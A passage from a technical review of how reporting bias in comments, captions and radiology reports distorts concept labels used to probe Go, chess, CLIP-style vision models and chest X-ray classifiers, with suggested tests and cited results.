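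The method of comparing layers adds some uncertainty. The summary graph shows how many labels score highest at each layer, but not by what margin. A rule-based label that reaches an AUC of 0.99 in an early layer has almost no room to improve later, so a small fluctuation can decide its best layer. The study also doesn't report where the control words peak. If words such as "opponents" also peak late, the abstractness of Go terms can't be the main reason those terms do.

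Researchers could separate the explanations with data they already have:

- For wall, eye and cut, they could compare the best layer for the keyword with the best layer for the rule, on the same positions. If late peaks come from the concept itself, the two should roughly coincide. If they come from the reviewer's choice of what to discuss, the keyword should peak later.
- They could keep only the positions that contain an eye and train probes to predict which ones the reviewer mentions. Since every position in this set has the concept, a late-layer advantage would have to come from something else.
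- They could use a Go engine to estimate how much each atari affects the winner's chances, then compare positions where that effect is similar. If the later layers lose their advantage, relevance to the game was probably responsible for it.

The first two tests also need a rule that matches what reviewers mean by the word, or a difference in definitions could look like a difference between layers. None of the tests works for a term such as "sente" until somebody has labelled its presence by hand. Until then, the late peaks show where it is easiest to predict what a reviewer will write, and are weak evidence about where the network represents a concept.

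### Game phase, "opponents" and shared games

The three highest-scoring keywords all belong to the start of the game. "Pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, scored 0.91 on both networks. "Joseki", a standard sequence of moves usually played in a corner, scored 0.87, and "fuseki", the opening itself, scored 0.85 and 0.84. The board fills up as the game goes on, so a probe can estimate the stage by counting stones, without detecting a pincer or a joseki.

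Suppose comments are spread evenly over the game, and reviewers use the word "fuseki" only in the first quarter, equally often throughout it. A classifier that only counts the stones on the board would rank each positive above the three quarters of other comments that come later, and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875, which is higher than the probe's actual score. The real distribution of comments will differ, but a probe can score well on an opening term without any knowledge of opening theory.

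If a probe only detects the opening, that may hardly count as an error for "fuseki", which means the opening, but it matters for "pincer", because most opening positions don't contain one. A probe that receives only the move number would be a suitable baseline. Control words such as "the" and "move" don't serve this purpose because they presumably occur throughout the game.

The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, above "atari", "eye" and nearly every other Go term. On the reinforcement-learning network, only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words correlate with particular Go concepts. They may be right, but the word could also come from a stock phrase that some reviewers use at the same point in every game, such as general advice at the end. Reading the comments that contain it would probably settle the question. "Opponents" doesn't name any feature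 of the board, so a score of 0.89 can't by itself show that a network represents the concept a word names.

Cross-validation could also have raised the scores. The paper doesn't say whether the ten folds kept each game's comments together. If the researchers assigned comments to folds at random, a test comment would have about 42 others from the same game in the training data. Neighbouring positions share most of their stones, and a reviewer may use the same word repeatedly during a long fight, so a probe could recognise the game instead of the concept. This would raise the scores of words that cluster within games, such as "ko", more than those of words spread evenly across games, so the comparison with control words wouldn't fully correct for it. The researchers released their code and data, so others can check how the folds were made and rerun the analysis with whole games held out.

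The chess study has less of this problem. McGrath and colleagues also split their data by position instead of by game, but they drew about 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, roughly one per game. When training AlphaZero itself, they also limited the number of positions per game, to at most about 30 on average, because successive positions are strongly correlated.

### Concepts computed by a chess engine

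McGrath and colleagues computed labels from the board position, partly with Stockfish 8 and partly with 116 rules of their own. Because no reviewer chose what to mention, their layer results show what can happen when labels depend only on the board.

In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the overall value of threats and the difference in the number of pieces were easiest to read from an early layer and much harder to read later. The researchers conclude that the network either uses such information and discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A checkmate threat by the opponent, however, became steadily easier to read throughout the network, so it peaked late. This gives some support to the abstraction explanation for Go, because it shows that a late peak can reflect the computation a concept requires and is not, on its own, a sign of bias in the labels.

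Computed labels have problems too, because a formula may not capture what people mean by a good position even when its output is recorded accurately. McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero's tenth layer and examined the largest errors. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because the engine's separate search through future moves will find it. A human player would also rate White's position much higher.

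Labels that combine facts with judgement are also hard to interpret. The probe predicted Stockfish's total for threats rather poorly, which might mean that AlphaZero failed to compute the threats or that it valued them differently. Splitting a broad concept into parts that a rule can define makes a low score easier to explain. For example, probes could accurately predict whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, so the network encoded at least some threats.

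That approach doesn't work for much of players' vocabulary. Tomlin and colleagues didn't try to write rules for sente or influence. Their keywords also include "aji" (possibilities left in a position), "thickness" (the strength of a group) and "overplay" (an overly aggressive move). A formula can approximate these ideas, but somebody has to choose it, and strong players may disagree with it. Comments are evidence of how players use such words, so they are worth collecting despite the omissions.

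Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used computed labels to produce commentary. For each concept, such as king safety, they scored 200,000 chess positions with Stockfish 8 and kept only the top 5% as positives and the bottom 5% as negatives. They then trained linear classifiers on the last shared layer of a Leela network before its outputs. This gives clean examples but excludes the middle 90% of positions, so success on the extremes doesn't show that the classifier can grade an ordinary position. Using only that layer is also risky because several of Stockfish's concepts had become hard to read in AlphaZero's later layers.

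To choose what to discuss, the system compares each concept's score before and after a move and prioritizes the concepts whose scores changed most. GPT-4o then writes the comment. A mention label combines whether a concept applies with whether it is worth discussing. Here, the classifier estimates the first, and the size of the change indicates the second. A similar measure of change would help test why Go reviewers mention some eyes and not others.

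Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves, including human comments from an online chess forum. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| People on the forum | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The human comments' low completeness score is consistent with people leaving out much of what is relevant, although it doesn't measure how often they mention a concept when it is present. The raters also agreed only weakly on completeness (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.54 for correctness). The correctness score is a more direct reason for caution, since labels taken from these comments would inherit their mistakes.

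Adding the concepts reduced the share of comments with a mistake about an immediate, tactical advantage from 40% to 26%, but the share with a mistake about a long-term, positional advantage went from 26% to 28%. With only 50 moves, small changes mean little, but the pattern is consistent with Stockfish's formulas capturing concrete threats better than long-term plans.

### Positions chosen by experts

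Experts can label concepts that have no agreed formula, but the way they choose examples matters. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a chess-playing transformer for six strategic themes, including knight outposts, control of the centre, and open files and diagonals. Their labels came from experts rather than from comments or an engine. For standard chess, they used the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting arrangement, they had experts choose 40 clear examples of each theme, 240 positions in all.

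A chess position filed under one theme can contain others. A board chosen to illustrate a knight outpost may also have an open file that the expert had no reason to record. If the negative examples for open files came from the other categories, some of them probably had open files that weren't labelled. The paper describes the negatives as boards without the concept but reports no check of this. The positive examples are biased towards clear cases, which are easier to recognise than typical ones.

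The layer results were the opposite of those for Go keywords. With the best-performing method, accuracy for well-defined concepts was around 80–85% in the early layers and had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's later layers move away from human concepts. This result counts against any general rule that the strategic ideas people talk about are found late in a network. It also fits poorly with the explanation based on relevance, since experts presumably classify a position by the theme that matters most in it. But the network, the game and the labels all differ from those in the Go study, so it is unclear which difference reversed the pattern.

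The labels also affect the paper's other main result. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960, with accuracy for knight outposts falling from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop could instead come from the probe, which may have learned features that accompany outposts in standard games but not in Chess960. Training and testing on Chess960 alone gave a similar 72.5%, but that figure could be low because there were only 40 examples of each theme.

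## Captions and tags as labels for images

No simple rule can list what is in a photograph, so checking a caption against its image takes a second set of labels, made by people who looked for particular objects whether or not they were worth mentioning. In COCO, each photograph comes with about five free-form captions and separate annotations that mark objects from a list of 80 categories. If no caption mentions the handbag on a chair, the annotations should still have a box around it, so a researcher can count omissions without labelling anything new.

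### How often five captions miss an object

Misra and colleagues made this count on about 80,000 photographs. They linked the 1,000 most common caption words by hand to the annotated categories, so that both "bike" and "bicycle" counted as bicycle. This covered 73 of the 80 categories. An object counted as mentioned if any of a photograph's five captions named it. Even by this generous standard, captions mentioned the most under-reported object only about half as often as it appeared. In many of the 20 most under-reported categories, most of the missed objects were small or medium-sized.

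A single caption would miss more objects than five pooled captions. If five captioners chose independently what to mention, and at least one of them mentioned an object half the time, each would mention it only 13% of the time. People tend to mention the same things, so the real rate for a single caption is probably higher, but it can't exceed 50%. Rates from pooled captions therefore aren't comparable with rates from single captions, such as the 11% that Berger and Ponti found for bags.

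Ordinary photographs would probably show larger gaps. COCO's collectors searched for images of particular objects, which tends to produce pictures where those objects are prominent. The seven missing categories may include the worst cases, because they were excluded for having names that aren't among the 1,000 most common caption words. COCO's annotators also overlooked some objects, presumably often the ones captioners skipped.

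### A classifier with separate outputs for presence and mention

Misra and colleagues then tried to recover presence from the captions alone. They built the identity for the probability of a mention into an image classifier, which handles each caption word in four steps:

1. A network computes features of the photograph, and a presence output uses them to estimate v, the probability that the concept is in it.
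2. A relevance output uses the network's features to estimate the mention rate r₁ and the spurious-mention rate r₀ for that photograph.
3. The classifier multiplies and adds these to get the probability of a mention, r₁v + r₀(1 − v).
4. Training compares that probability with the captions and adjusts all the parts together. The object annotations play no role.

Suppose a photograph of a football match has a fence in the background that no caption mentions. An ordinary classifier has to lower its only output for "fence". The two-part classifier can learn v = 0.9, r₁ = 0.1 and r₀ = 0, which gives a mention probability of 0.09. It then predicts the captions correctly while v still indicates that a fence is present. In the paper's examples, the trained model assigns a higher mention probability to a fence between a person and a bear than to a fence at a football match.

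The test uses object annotations that were never part of the model's training data. The table adds the model's two outputs to the comparison between training on captions and training on presence.

| Classifier | Average precision on the object annotations (73 categories) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier trained on captions | 63.7 |
| Two-part classifier, mention output | 66.5 |
| Two-part classifier, presence output | 66.8 |
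| Classifier trained on the object annotations | 76.3 |

The presence output closes about a quarter of the gap between caption labels and true labels. But the mention output scores only 0.3 points lower, and a model that had cleanly separated the two should show a larger difference. Misra and colleagues point out that these 73 categories have less label noise for large objects than the full set of 1,000 words. If they are right, the only test against true presence labels used the concepts where separating mention from presence matters least.

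The source of the other 2.8 points is also unclear. The researchers gave the ordinary classifier as many parameters as their own and found no improvement, but they report this check only for predicting caption words, not for detecting objects.

On caption words, nearly all the gain came from letting the mention rate depend on the image. The image-dependent version beat the ordinary classifier by 2.3 points, while a version with a fixed rate for each word beat it by only 0.3. This small gain is expected if a constant rate doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. The difference is good evidence that what people omit depends on the picture. But the model was scored against the captions, so the results are little evidence of whether it detects what the captions omit.

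The most impressive result in the paper has the same limitation. On about 89,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with users' tags as labels, average precision rose from 5.7 to 11.2. The researchers scored this on other tags from the same site, so the model became about twice as good at predicting how people tag, but this is no evidence that it detects objects better. The presence output scored 9.8, lower than the mention output's 11.2, as it should if the target is tagging. Predicting mentions is still useful, since feeding the mention outputs to an automatic captioner improved its captions. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (2014), an earlier study of Flickr tags, tested its classifiers separately on users' tags and on objective annotations. Its method assumed that users omit tags at random, an assumption that Misra and colleagues dropped.

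### Why captions can't determine the split

In the fence example, v = 0.9 and r₁ = 0.1 give a mention probability of 0.09, and so do v = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.9. The first pair describes a fence that is probably visible but rarely mentioned, and the second a fence that is probably absent but would usually be mentioned if it were visible. Both pairs fit the captions equally well, and more captions wouldn't help distinguish them, because the loss depends only on the mention probability.

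The way training starts is one of two design choices that push the model towards the first kind of answer. For the first two of four passes through the data, Misra and colleagues fixed the relevance output as if people always mentioned what is present and never mentioned what is absent, so the presence output was simply a mention classifier. The relevance output can account for some of the omissions only in the last two passes, and how many it accounts for depends on the details of training.

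The two outputs also receive different inputs. In the version tested against the object annotations, the presence output uses a 12 × 12 grid over the photograph and responds if any part of the grid shows the concept, while the relevance output uses features averaged over the whole image. This should make the presence output rely more on local evidence and the relevance output more on context. That suits the fence, which people mention or ignore depending on the scene, better than it suits a small handbag. The local evidence that reveals the handbag also shows that it is small and likely to go unmentioned, so the presence output can learn not to respond to it.

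The paper's analysis of the problem remains more relevant than its classifier. The newer methods below also take their vocabulary from captions, either directly or through a network trained on them, and none has a separate output for the decision to mention something.

### Naming what an encoder represents

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into activations. Some encoders learn from images alone, so researchers who want to describe what such an encoder represents have to supply the names. Yoshai and Shaked (2026) do this in *CAPTOR* by counting captions.

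The method starts from 15,000 captioned COCO photographs. The encoder divides each photograph into patches and computes activations for each patch. A clustering algorithm sorts the patches by activation into 640 groups, which the paper calls visual words. One visual word might contain patches of fur, and another patches of sky. For a term such as "dog", the method compares how much of the image each visual word covers when the caption mentions a dog and when it doesn't. It then shuffles the captions among the photographs 200 times to find out how large a difference chance can produce, and expresses the real difference as a multiple of the chance difference. In the simplest version, a patch in a new photograph gets the term that scores highest for its visual word.

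These are ordinary mention labels, and they work surprisingly well. On patches that a single object mostly fills, the method scored 0.565, where 1 means the named areas match the annotated ones exactly. A linear probe trained on object annotations for the same activations scored 0.587. The formula for steering vectors may explain why the loss is small. If mention depended only on presence, mention labels would only shorten the difference between the two groups of images. For a concept that appears in few photographs, they would hardly shorten it, because omissions add few images containing the concept to the large unmentioned group.

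With rare terms, the problem is instead that the method has too few examples. "Handbag" appears in 34 of the 15,000 captions, "toaster" in 15 and "hair drier" in none. Yoshai and Shaked excluded the last two from the scores. The strongest signal for "handbag" is 1.9 times the chance level, compared with 10.5 times for "person". The caption counts can't show how much of the shortage comes from captions leaving out visible objects, since the counts also depend on how many photographs contain those objects. Checking the captions against COCO's annotations could show this.

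Captions also cause the method to mislabel objects. It labels 60% of patches showing cups as "dining table", 55% of those showing microwaves as "oven" and 54% of those showing potted plants as "vase". Yoshai and Shaked attribute such errors to captions that usually mention the two objects together. Omissions probably contribute too, because when a caption mentions the table but not the cups, the method associates the cups' patches with the table.

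The researchers tried a correction that fits all the terms at once, so that each term gets credit only for what the others don't account for. It raised the share of correctly labelled microwave patches from 25% to 34%, but slightly lowered the overall score on COCO, so they didn't use it there. It helped on another collection, Pascal VOC. The correction divides credit among the terms in a caption, so it can't directly credit cups that appear in an image but aren't mentioned in its caption.

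The effect on surfaces and materials is stronger. Yoshai and Shaked note that captions rarely name surfaces and materials, and they exclude benchmarks built on these categories from the method's scope. Even if an encoder groups patches of plaster or asphalt perfectly consistently, the group will have no name or will take the name of something people mention when the material is in view. In tests that included the background, the method labelled snow as "skis" and water as "surfboard". A researcher who trusted these names would mistake the encoder's representation of snow for a representation of skis.

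The choice of score can hide such errors. The researchers compared their statistic with an older one, the fraction of a visual word's patches that come from images whose captions name the term. The older statistic labelled more patches correctly, 80.6% against 77.1%, because it favours terms that appear in many captions. It did worse, 0.555 against 0.567, on the measure that gives every category equal weight. Someone who looked only at the percentage of correct patches would choose the older statistic, which follows captioners' habits more closely.

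The clearest case of a naming error comes from lung cancer. The captions come from figures in the PathCap collection of pathology images, and the task is to tell tumour from stroma, the supporting tissue around it. Using an encoder called CONCH, the method labelled 48% of stroma patches as "tumor". The rate was still 42% for patches that were at least 95% stroma, so the mistake wasn't confined to borders. Yet the visual words themselves separated the two tissues fairly well. Naming each visual word after the tissue it mostly contained would have given a score of 0.475, compared with 0.325 for the names from captions, although the second figure comes from a coarser grid. Yoshai and Shaked explain that pathologists use "tumor" in captions for the whole lesion, including its stroma.

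### What captions written by a model miss

Researchers can now have a vision-language model describe every image in a collection and extract labels from the descriptions. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) measured what this method misses on six collections that already had labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. They prompted two models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, with "Describe this image in detail". A language model then judged whether each caption stated or implied a given attribute.

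As an alternative, the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. In the table, precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that a method finds, and F1 combines the two. All figures are averages over the six collections.

| Source of the labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
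|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-NeXT captions | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The newer captioner, LLaVA-NeXT, finds more of the true cases but still misses about 40%. Its captions have a recall of 0.82 for actions, such as fishing or playing a guitar, and about 0.5 for backgrounds and facial attributes. For actions, their F1 is slightly higher than that of the features (0.80 against 0.78).

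Omission accounts for only some of the missing recall, since the paper's failure examples include at least three kinds of error. BLIP-2 describes a man with blond hair as "a man with a beard and a black jacket", which leaves out the hair. LLaVA-NeXT mentions "short, light-colored hair", which is true but too vague to count. It also describes a drawing of an ant as a grasshopper, which is a mistake about what the image shows. Asking the model directly whether the man's hair is blond would help separate these errors. If it answers correctly, it recognised the colour but left it out of the description.

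The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because Choi and Lim used labelled examples to pick the feature that best matched each attribute and to tune its cut-off, but gave the captions no such help. The difference between 0.72 and 0.58 therefore reflects both the loss from using captions and the benefit of using labels. The recall figures are more informative on their own, as an estimate of how much a researcher would miss by treating a detailed machine-written caption as a list of what is in the image.

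In the same paper, Choi and Lim also used the objects named in human captions as labels when looking for biases in COCO photographs with several objects. They found that dogs were associated with couches and living rooms, cats with indoor scenes, and birds with feeders and trees. Strictly, these are the settings in which people mention a dog, a cat or a bird. Captions may omit a dog at the edge of a street scene, which would overstate the link between dogs and homes. Repeating the analysis with COCO's object annotations would show whether such omissions affect the results.

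### How CLIP inherits the habits of captioners

CLIP can also produce concept labels for images that have no captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar activations. A researcher computes the similarity between a photograph and the word "beak" and treats a high score as a sign that a beak is present. Many concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a list of concepts and then predict its class from those scores, get their concepts this way.

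People wrote the captions CLIP learned from, even though nobody writes a caption at that stage. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, explain how people's captioning habits can carry over. During training, the image encoder has to produce activations that match a caption it doesn't receive. The caption will mention only a little of what is in the image, so the encoder does best by giving most weight to what captions usually mention.

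This predicts that the mention rate matters, not how often a word occurs overall. Captions in the LAION collection contain words for attributes, such as colours, more often than words for objects. Yet in most of the 98 CLIP-like models the researchers examined, sharing an object made two images more similar than sharing an attribute did.

To test the explanation, Schrodi and colleagues trained small models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in properties such as colour, size and thickness. They trained five versions, each with captions that always mentioned a different property, plus one of the others chosen at random. Each model gave most weight to the property its captions always mentioned, and the effect was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder. In another experiment, they kept the images the same and added more properties to the captions. The bias towards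 the digit shrank and accuracy improved. Because only the captions changed, this is causal evidence that how often captions mention a property affects how much an encoder emphasises it, at least for simple pictures.

In the same paper, a stronger bias towards objects didn't clearly go with worse recognition of attributes across the 98 models, and models that recognised objects better usually recognised attributes better too. An encoder can represent a property that has little effect on the overall similarity score, so a probe trained on presence labels might still find it.

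How much an omission matters also depends on the concept. Kamath and colleagues argue that models can learn colours despite reporting bias because a colour looks much the same on different objects, so captions about black shoes also help with black horses. Scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" have no such visual similarity. On the four kinds of language the researchers had found to be scarce in captions, open models averaged 54 points below people unless their training data deliberately covered these skills. The researchers estimate, by extrapolating from CLIP models of different sizes, that matching people would take impractically large amounts of data or numbers of parameters. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help. A CLIP score for "three dogs" or "no helmet" is therefore a poor label, even where the score for "dog" is a good one.

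Longer captions may help less than their length suggests, because details that come late in a caption may have little influence on models like CLIP. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that single-sentence captions dominate the training data of CLIP and similar models, and that their text encoders give too much weight to the beginning of a text. When the researchers put copies of the sentence "This is a photo." in front of a detailed caption, the models became worse at matching the caption to its image.

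### Scores for parts that are out of view

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's scores depend on the presence of a concept. They chose concepts strongly tied to one class, such as a part of a bird, and compared images of that class with the part visible, images of the same class with the part not visible, and images of another class that lacks the part. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept scored higher, so 0.5 is chance level.

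| Collection | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The average score changes by less than 0.2 depending on whether the part is visible, but by 1.4 to 4.4 depending on the class of the image. The score for "beak" mostly reflects whether the image is of something that normally has a beak. The paper calls this concept hallucination.

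Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to remove the part of the score that comes from context. CLIP's image encoder has many attention heads, and each contributes to the score from different places in the image. The researchers gave more weight to the heads whose contributions overlapped with outlines of the concept and less to the others. The AUC for telling visible from hidden parts rose from 0.49–0.55 to 0.53–0.60, which is still close to chance. The outlines are presence labels, so the method needs some of the annotation that CLIP was supposed to replace.

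The correction lowered the bottleneck models' accuracy at predicting the class by less than one percentage point. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use it, but it also means that a bottleneck model's accuracy doesn't show whether its concepts are present in the image. For example, a model can classify a bird correctly even if its score for "beak" only reflects whether the image shows a bird.

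### Reporting bias or recognition error

These results are consistent with reporting bias. People who caption a photograph of a sparrow seldom mention its beak, and whether they do may depend little on how clearly it shows, so training on these captions may only weakly link the word to visible beaks. But the experiment didn't vary the captions, and other causes would produce similar scores. Beaks nearly always appear with birds, so even a classifier trained on perfect presence labels could learn to respond to the bird instead of the beak, much as the horse probes responded to images with no horses. A beak may also be too small for the encoder to resolve. Kazmierczak and colleagues add that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which can raise the score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

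The same ambiguity affects evidence about prominent objects. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, found that CLIP's image encoder favours larger objects and its text encoder favours the object mentioned first. In examples from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), a plane or bus dominates the photograph, and the regions that CLIP uses for "person" fall in odd places away from the vehicle. The paper attributes this partly to training on web captions, which encourages the encoder to start with the most prominent object and treat the rest as its context. That is plausible, since captioners also skip small things. But small things are also harder to see, so both explanations predict a bias towards large objects.

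A probe trained on presence labels can distinguish between some of the possibilities. If it can tell from CLIP's activations whether the beak is visible, the encoder has recognised the beak and the error arises when CLIP matches the image to the word. The lung tissue example fits this pattern, although the names there came from counting captions. If the probe fails, the cause is still unclear, because training on captions may have taught the encoder to discard details they don't mention. The same probe can then be run on an encoder trained without text, such as DINOv2. If it succeeds there, the image contains enough detail and the captions are a more likely cause of CLIP's failure, though the two encoders also differ in their training images and methods.

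COCO allows a further check because it provides both the size of each object and how often people mention it. A researcher could match objects from different categories by size and position, then compare CLIP's errors on those that captioners usually mention with its errors on those they usually leave out. Any remaining difference would be hard to explain by size alone, but some categories might still be easier to recognise than others, which the DINOv2 probe could help measure.

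## Radiology reports checked against the images

Radiologists write reports on the X-rays they examine, and researchers have turned hundreds of thousands of these reports into labels for image models. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, contains 224,316 chest X-rays, and MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, contains 377,110. In both, a program searches the report for each study and labels the study for 14 categories, such as an enlarged heart.

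For some smaller datasets, radiologists have labelled the same studies twice, once from the report alone and once from the image alone. Comparing the two sets of labels gives a direct count of the findings that experts leave out of their reports. The report labels also avoid the mistakes that a keyword search makes with negations.

### Enlarged hearts and medical devices

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 chest X-ray studies for *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*. Most of the studies had at least one abnormality in the report. One group of radiologists labelled the images and another labelled the reports. The precision and recall in the table are calculated with the image labels taken as correct.

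| Finding | Positive by image | Positive by report | Precision of the reports | Recall of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | 728 | 683 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 121 | 37 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 143 | 257 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Medical device or foreign body | 186 | 81 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The reports left out more than half of the devices, but when a report named a device, the image readers nearly always found one. For enlarged hearts, judging from the figures, only about 13 studies were positive in both the reports and the image readings.

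Suppose a detector marked exactly the 121 hearts that the image readers marked. Its AUC against the report labels would be only 0.62, while a detector that matched the readers exactly on devices would score about 0.93. A researcher who compared the two scores would conclude that the network represents devices much better than hearts.

Two radiologists reviewed selected disagreements and concluded that in the overwhelming majority, the report covered only what mattered for the reason the scan was ordered. It left out findings that called for no action, such as catheters and staples, anything unchanged since the last scan, and signs of age such as arthritis in the spine. Olatunji and colleagues don't count the cases by cause, so this conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. It fits the devices missing from reports well, but it can't explain why consolidation appears far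 more often in the reports than in the images. They also describe borderline findings, which a cautious reporter may mention with a caveat and an image labeller may ignore.

### Omissions, labelling rules and earlier scans

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) made the same comparison on 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists labelled each image, and the majority vote became its label. Another radiologist labelled the reports, and the researchers counted any condition a report didn't mention as negative. (*CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, keeps "unmentioned" separate from "negative" because radiologists often don't state negative findings.) Some report labels were "uncertain", so the researchers calculated agreement twice. The mean kappa for the eight most common categories was 0.31 when they treated all the uncertain labels as wrong and 0.43 when they treated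 them all as right.

| Condition | Positive by image | Of these, negative by report | Negative by image but positive by report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart) | 253 | 223 | 5 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 100 | 50 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 153 | 75 | 31 |
| Support devices | 261 | 53 | 13 |
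| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 78 | 26 | 49 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 104 | 11 | 65 |

The reports were negative for two thirds of the enlarged hearts. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and reporters don't keep describing an enlarged heart unless something important changes. The reports mentioned 80% of devices, compared with 43% in the earlier study. The mention rate of a concept can therefore differ greatly between collections, although the earlier study's device category also included foreign bodies.

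Some of the enlarged hearts that the report labeller missed were mentioned in the longer Findings section but not in the Impression, the summary at the end. The labeller read only the Impression. The two sections can differ a lot. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labelled them separately for 735 MIMIC-CXR studies, and the mean kappa between sections of the same report was 0.31 for four common conditions.

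Some findings are missing even when researchers search the whole report. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label a set of CheXpert images, then compared the labels with both sections of the reports. The reports didn't mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts, 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis and 16 of 142 effusions. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, so some of the unmentioned findings may be doubtful.

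The 223 cases of enlarged mediastinum look like the worst omission, and a labelling rule can explain at most 65 of them. The report labeller was instructed to mark only the most specific condition, so a report of an enlarged heart didn't also count as an enlarged mediastinum. The image labellers had no such rule. Jain and colleagues attribute the 223 cases to this difference, but by the paper's own counts the report labeller marked the heart as enlarged in at most 65 of the 500 studies. The rest probably come from both true omissions, many of them in reports that also left out the enlarged heart, and a low threshold among the image labellers, who found an enlarged mediastinum in half of all the studies.

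Effusion and edema show the opposite pattern, with more cases in the reports than in the images. One radiologist wrote "decreased pulmonary edema", which requires comparing the X-ray with an earlier one. The image labellers had no earlier X-ray and saw too little fluid to call it edema. The report may well be right about the patient, but the label partly depends on information that a network given only the latest image doesn't have.

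### Omissions that depend on the image

Jain and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, to predict the image labels from the report labels. When a report mentioned atelectasis, the odds that the image showed a support device were 0.28 times the odds when it did not. They suggest that patients with support devices are mostly in intensive care, where radiologists have more urgent findings to report than atelectasis. If that is right, a probe trained on report labels for atelectasis could raise its score by detecting the absence of support devices.

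Devices were also less likely when a report mentioned a fracture (0.17 times the odds), but here the paper's explanation is that fractures are usually X-rayed in emergency departments and clinics. If so, fractures and devices really do occur together less often, and reporting habits don't cause the pattern.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested more directly whether omission depends on the image. Among images in which radiologists had confirmed a condition, they compared those whose reports mentioned it with those whose reports didn't. For enlarged hearts, the two groups differed by more than chance would explain, so the reporters weren't omitting the condition at random. They found no difference for atelectasis or effusion, which counts somewhat against the explanation based on tubes. However, they used a set of only 500 images, so they could easily have missed a difference.

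### How far to trust the image labels

An omission rate is only as accurate as the image labels used to calculate it, and radiologists often disagree about images. Fytas and colleagues had two radiologists label the images and the reports of 650 studies from Cambridge hospitals. Before a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images, their kappa on the images ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for effusion. On the reports, it was between 0.80 and 0.94.

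Report labels are therefore much easier to reproduce, but this shows only that people agree about what a report says. Across 12 conditions, the reports were negative for 469 of the 794 image positives (59%), and the image labels were negative for 245 of the 618 report positives (40%). For atelectasis, 123 of 165 image positives weren't positive in the reports. With agreement as low as 0.15, a different pair of radiologists might have rejected many of those 123, so the true omission rate for atelectasis is very uncertain. The rate for effusion is based on more reliable labels.

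For consolidation, most disagreements were in the opposite direction, with 93 of 148 report positives not confirmed from the image. The senior radiologist explained that a reporting radiologist who knows the patient's history can often tell consolidation from other causes of a pale patch. Someone with only the image may have to use the broader term "lung opacity".

The choice of labels also changed which models looked best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a range of X-ray models by AUC, first on image labels and then on report labels. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96 for effusion. For atelectasis, the correlation was about 0.21 among the vision-language models fine-tuned for the task, so a model's rank on one set of labels was a poor guide to its rank on the other. Most of the models had learned from reports, yet their average AUC for consolidation was higher on the image labels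 (0.77) than on the report labels (0.71). We would expect this if the report labels depend partly on the patient's history, which no model can find in the image.

### Predicting image labels from the report

VisualCheXbert is Jain and colleagues' attempt to get better labels out of reports. It predicts what a radiologist would see in the image from the text of the Impression. They built it in four steps:

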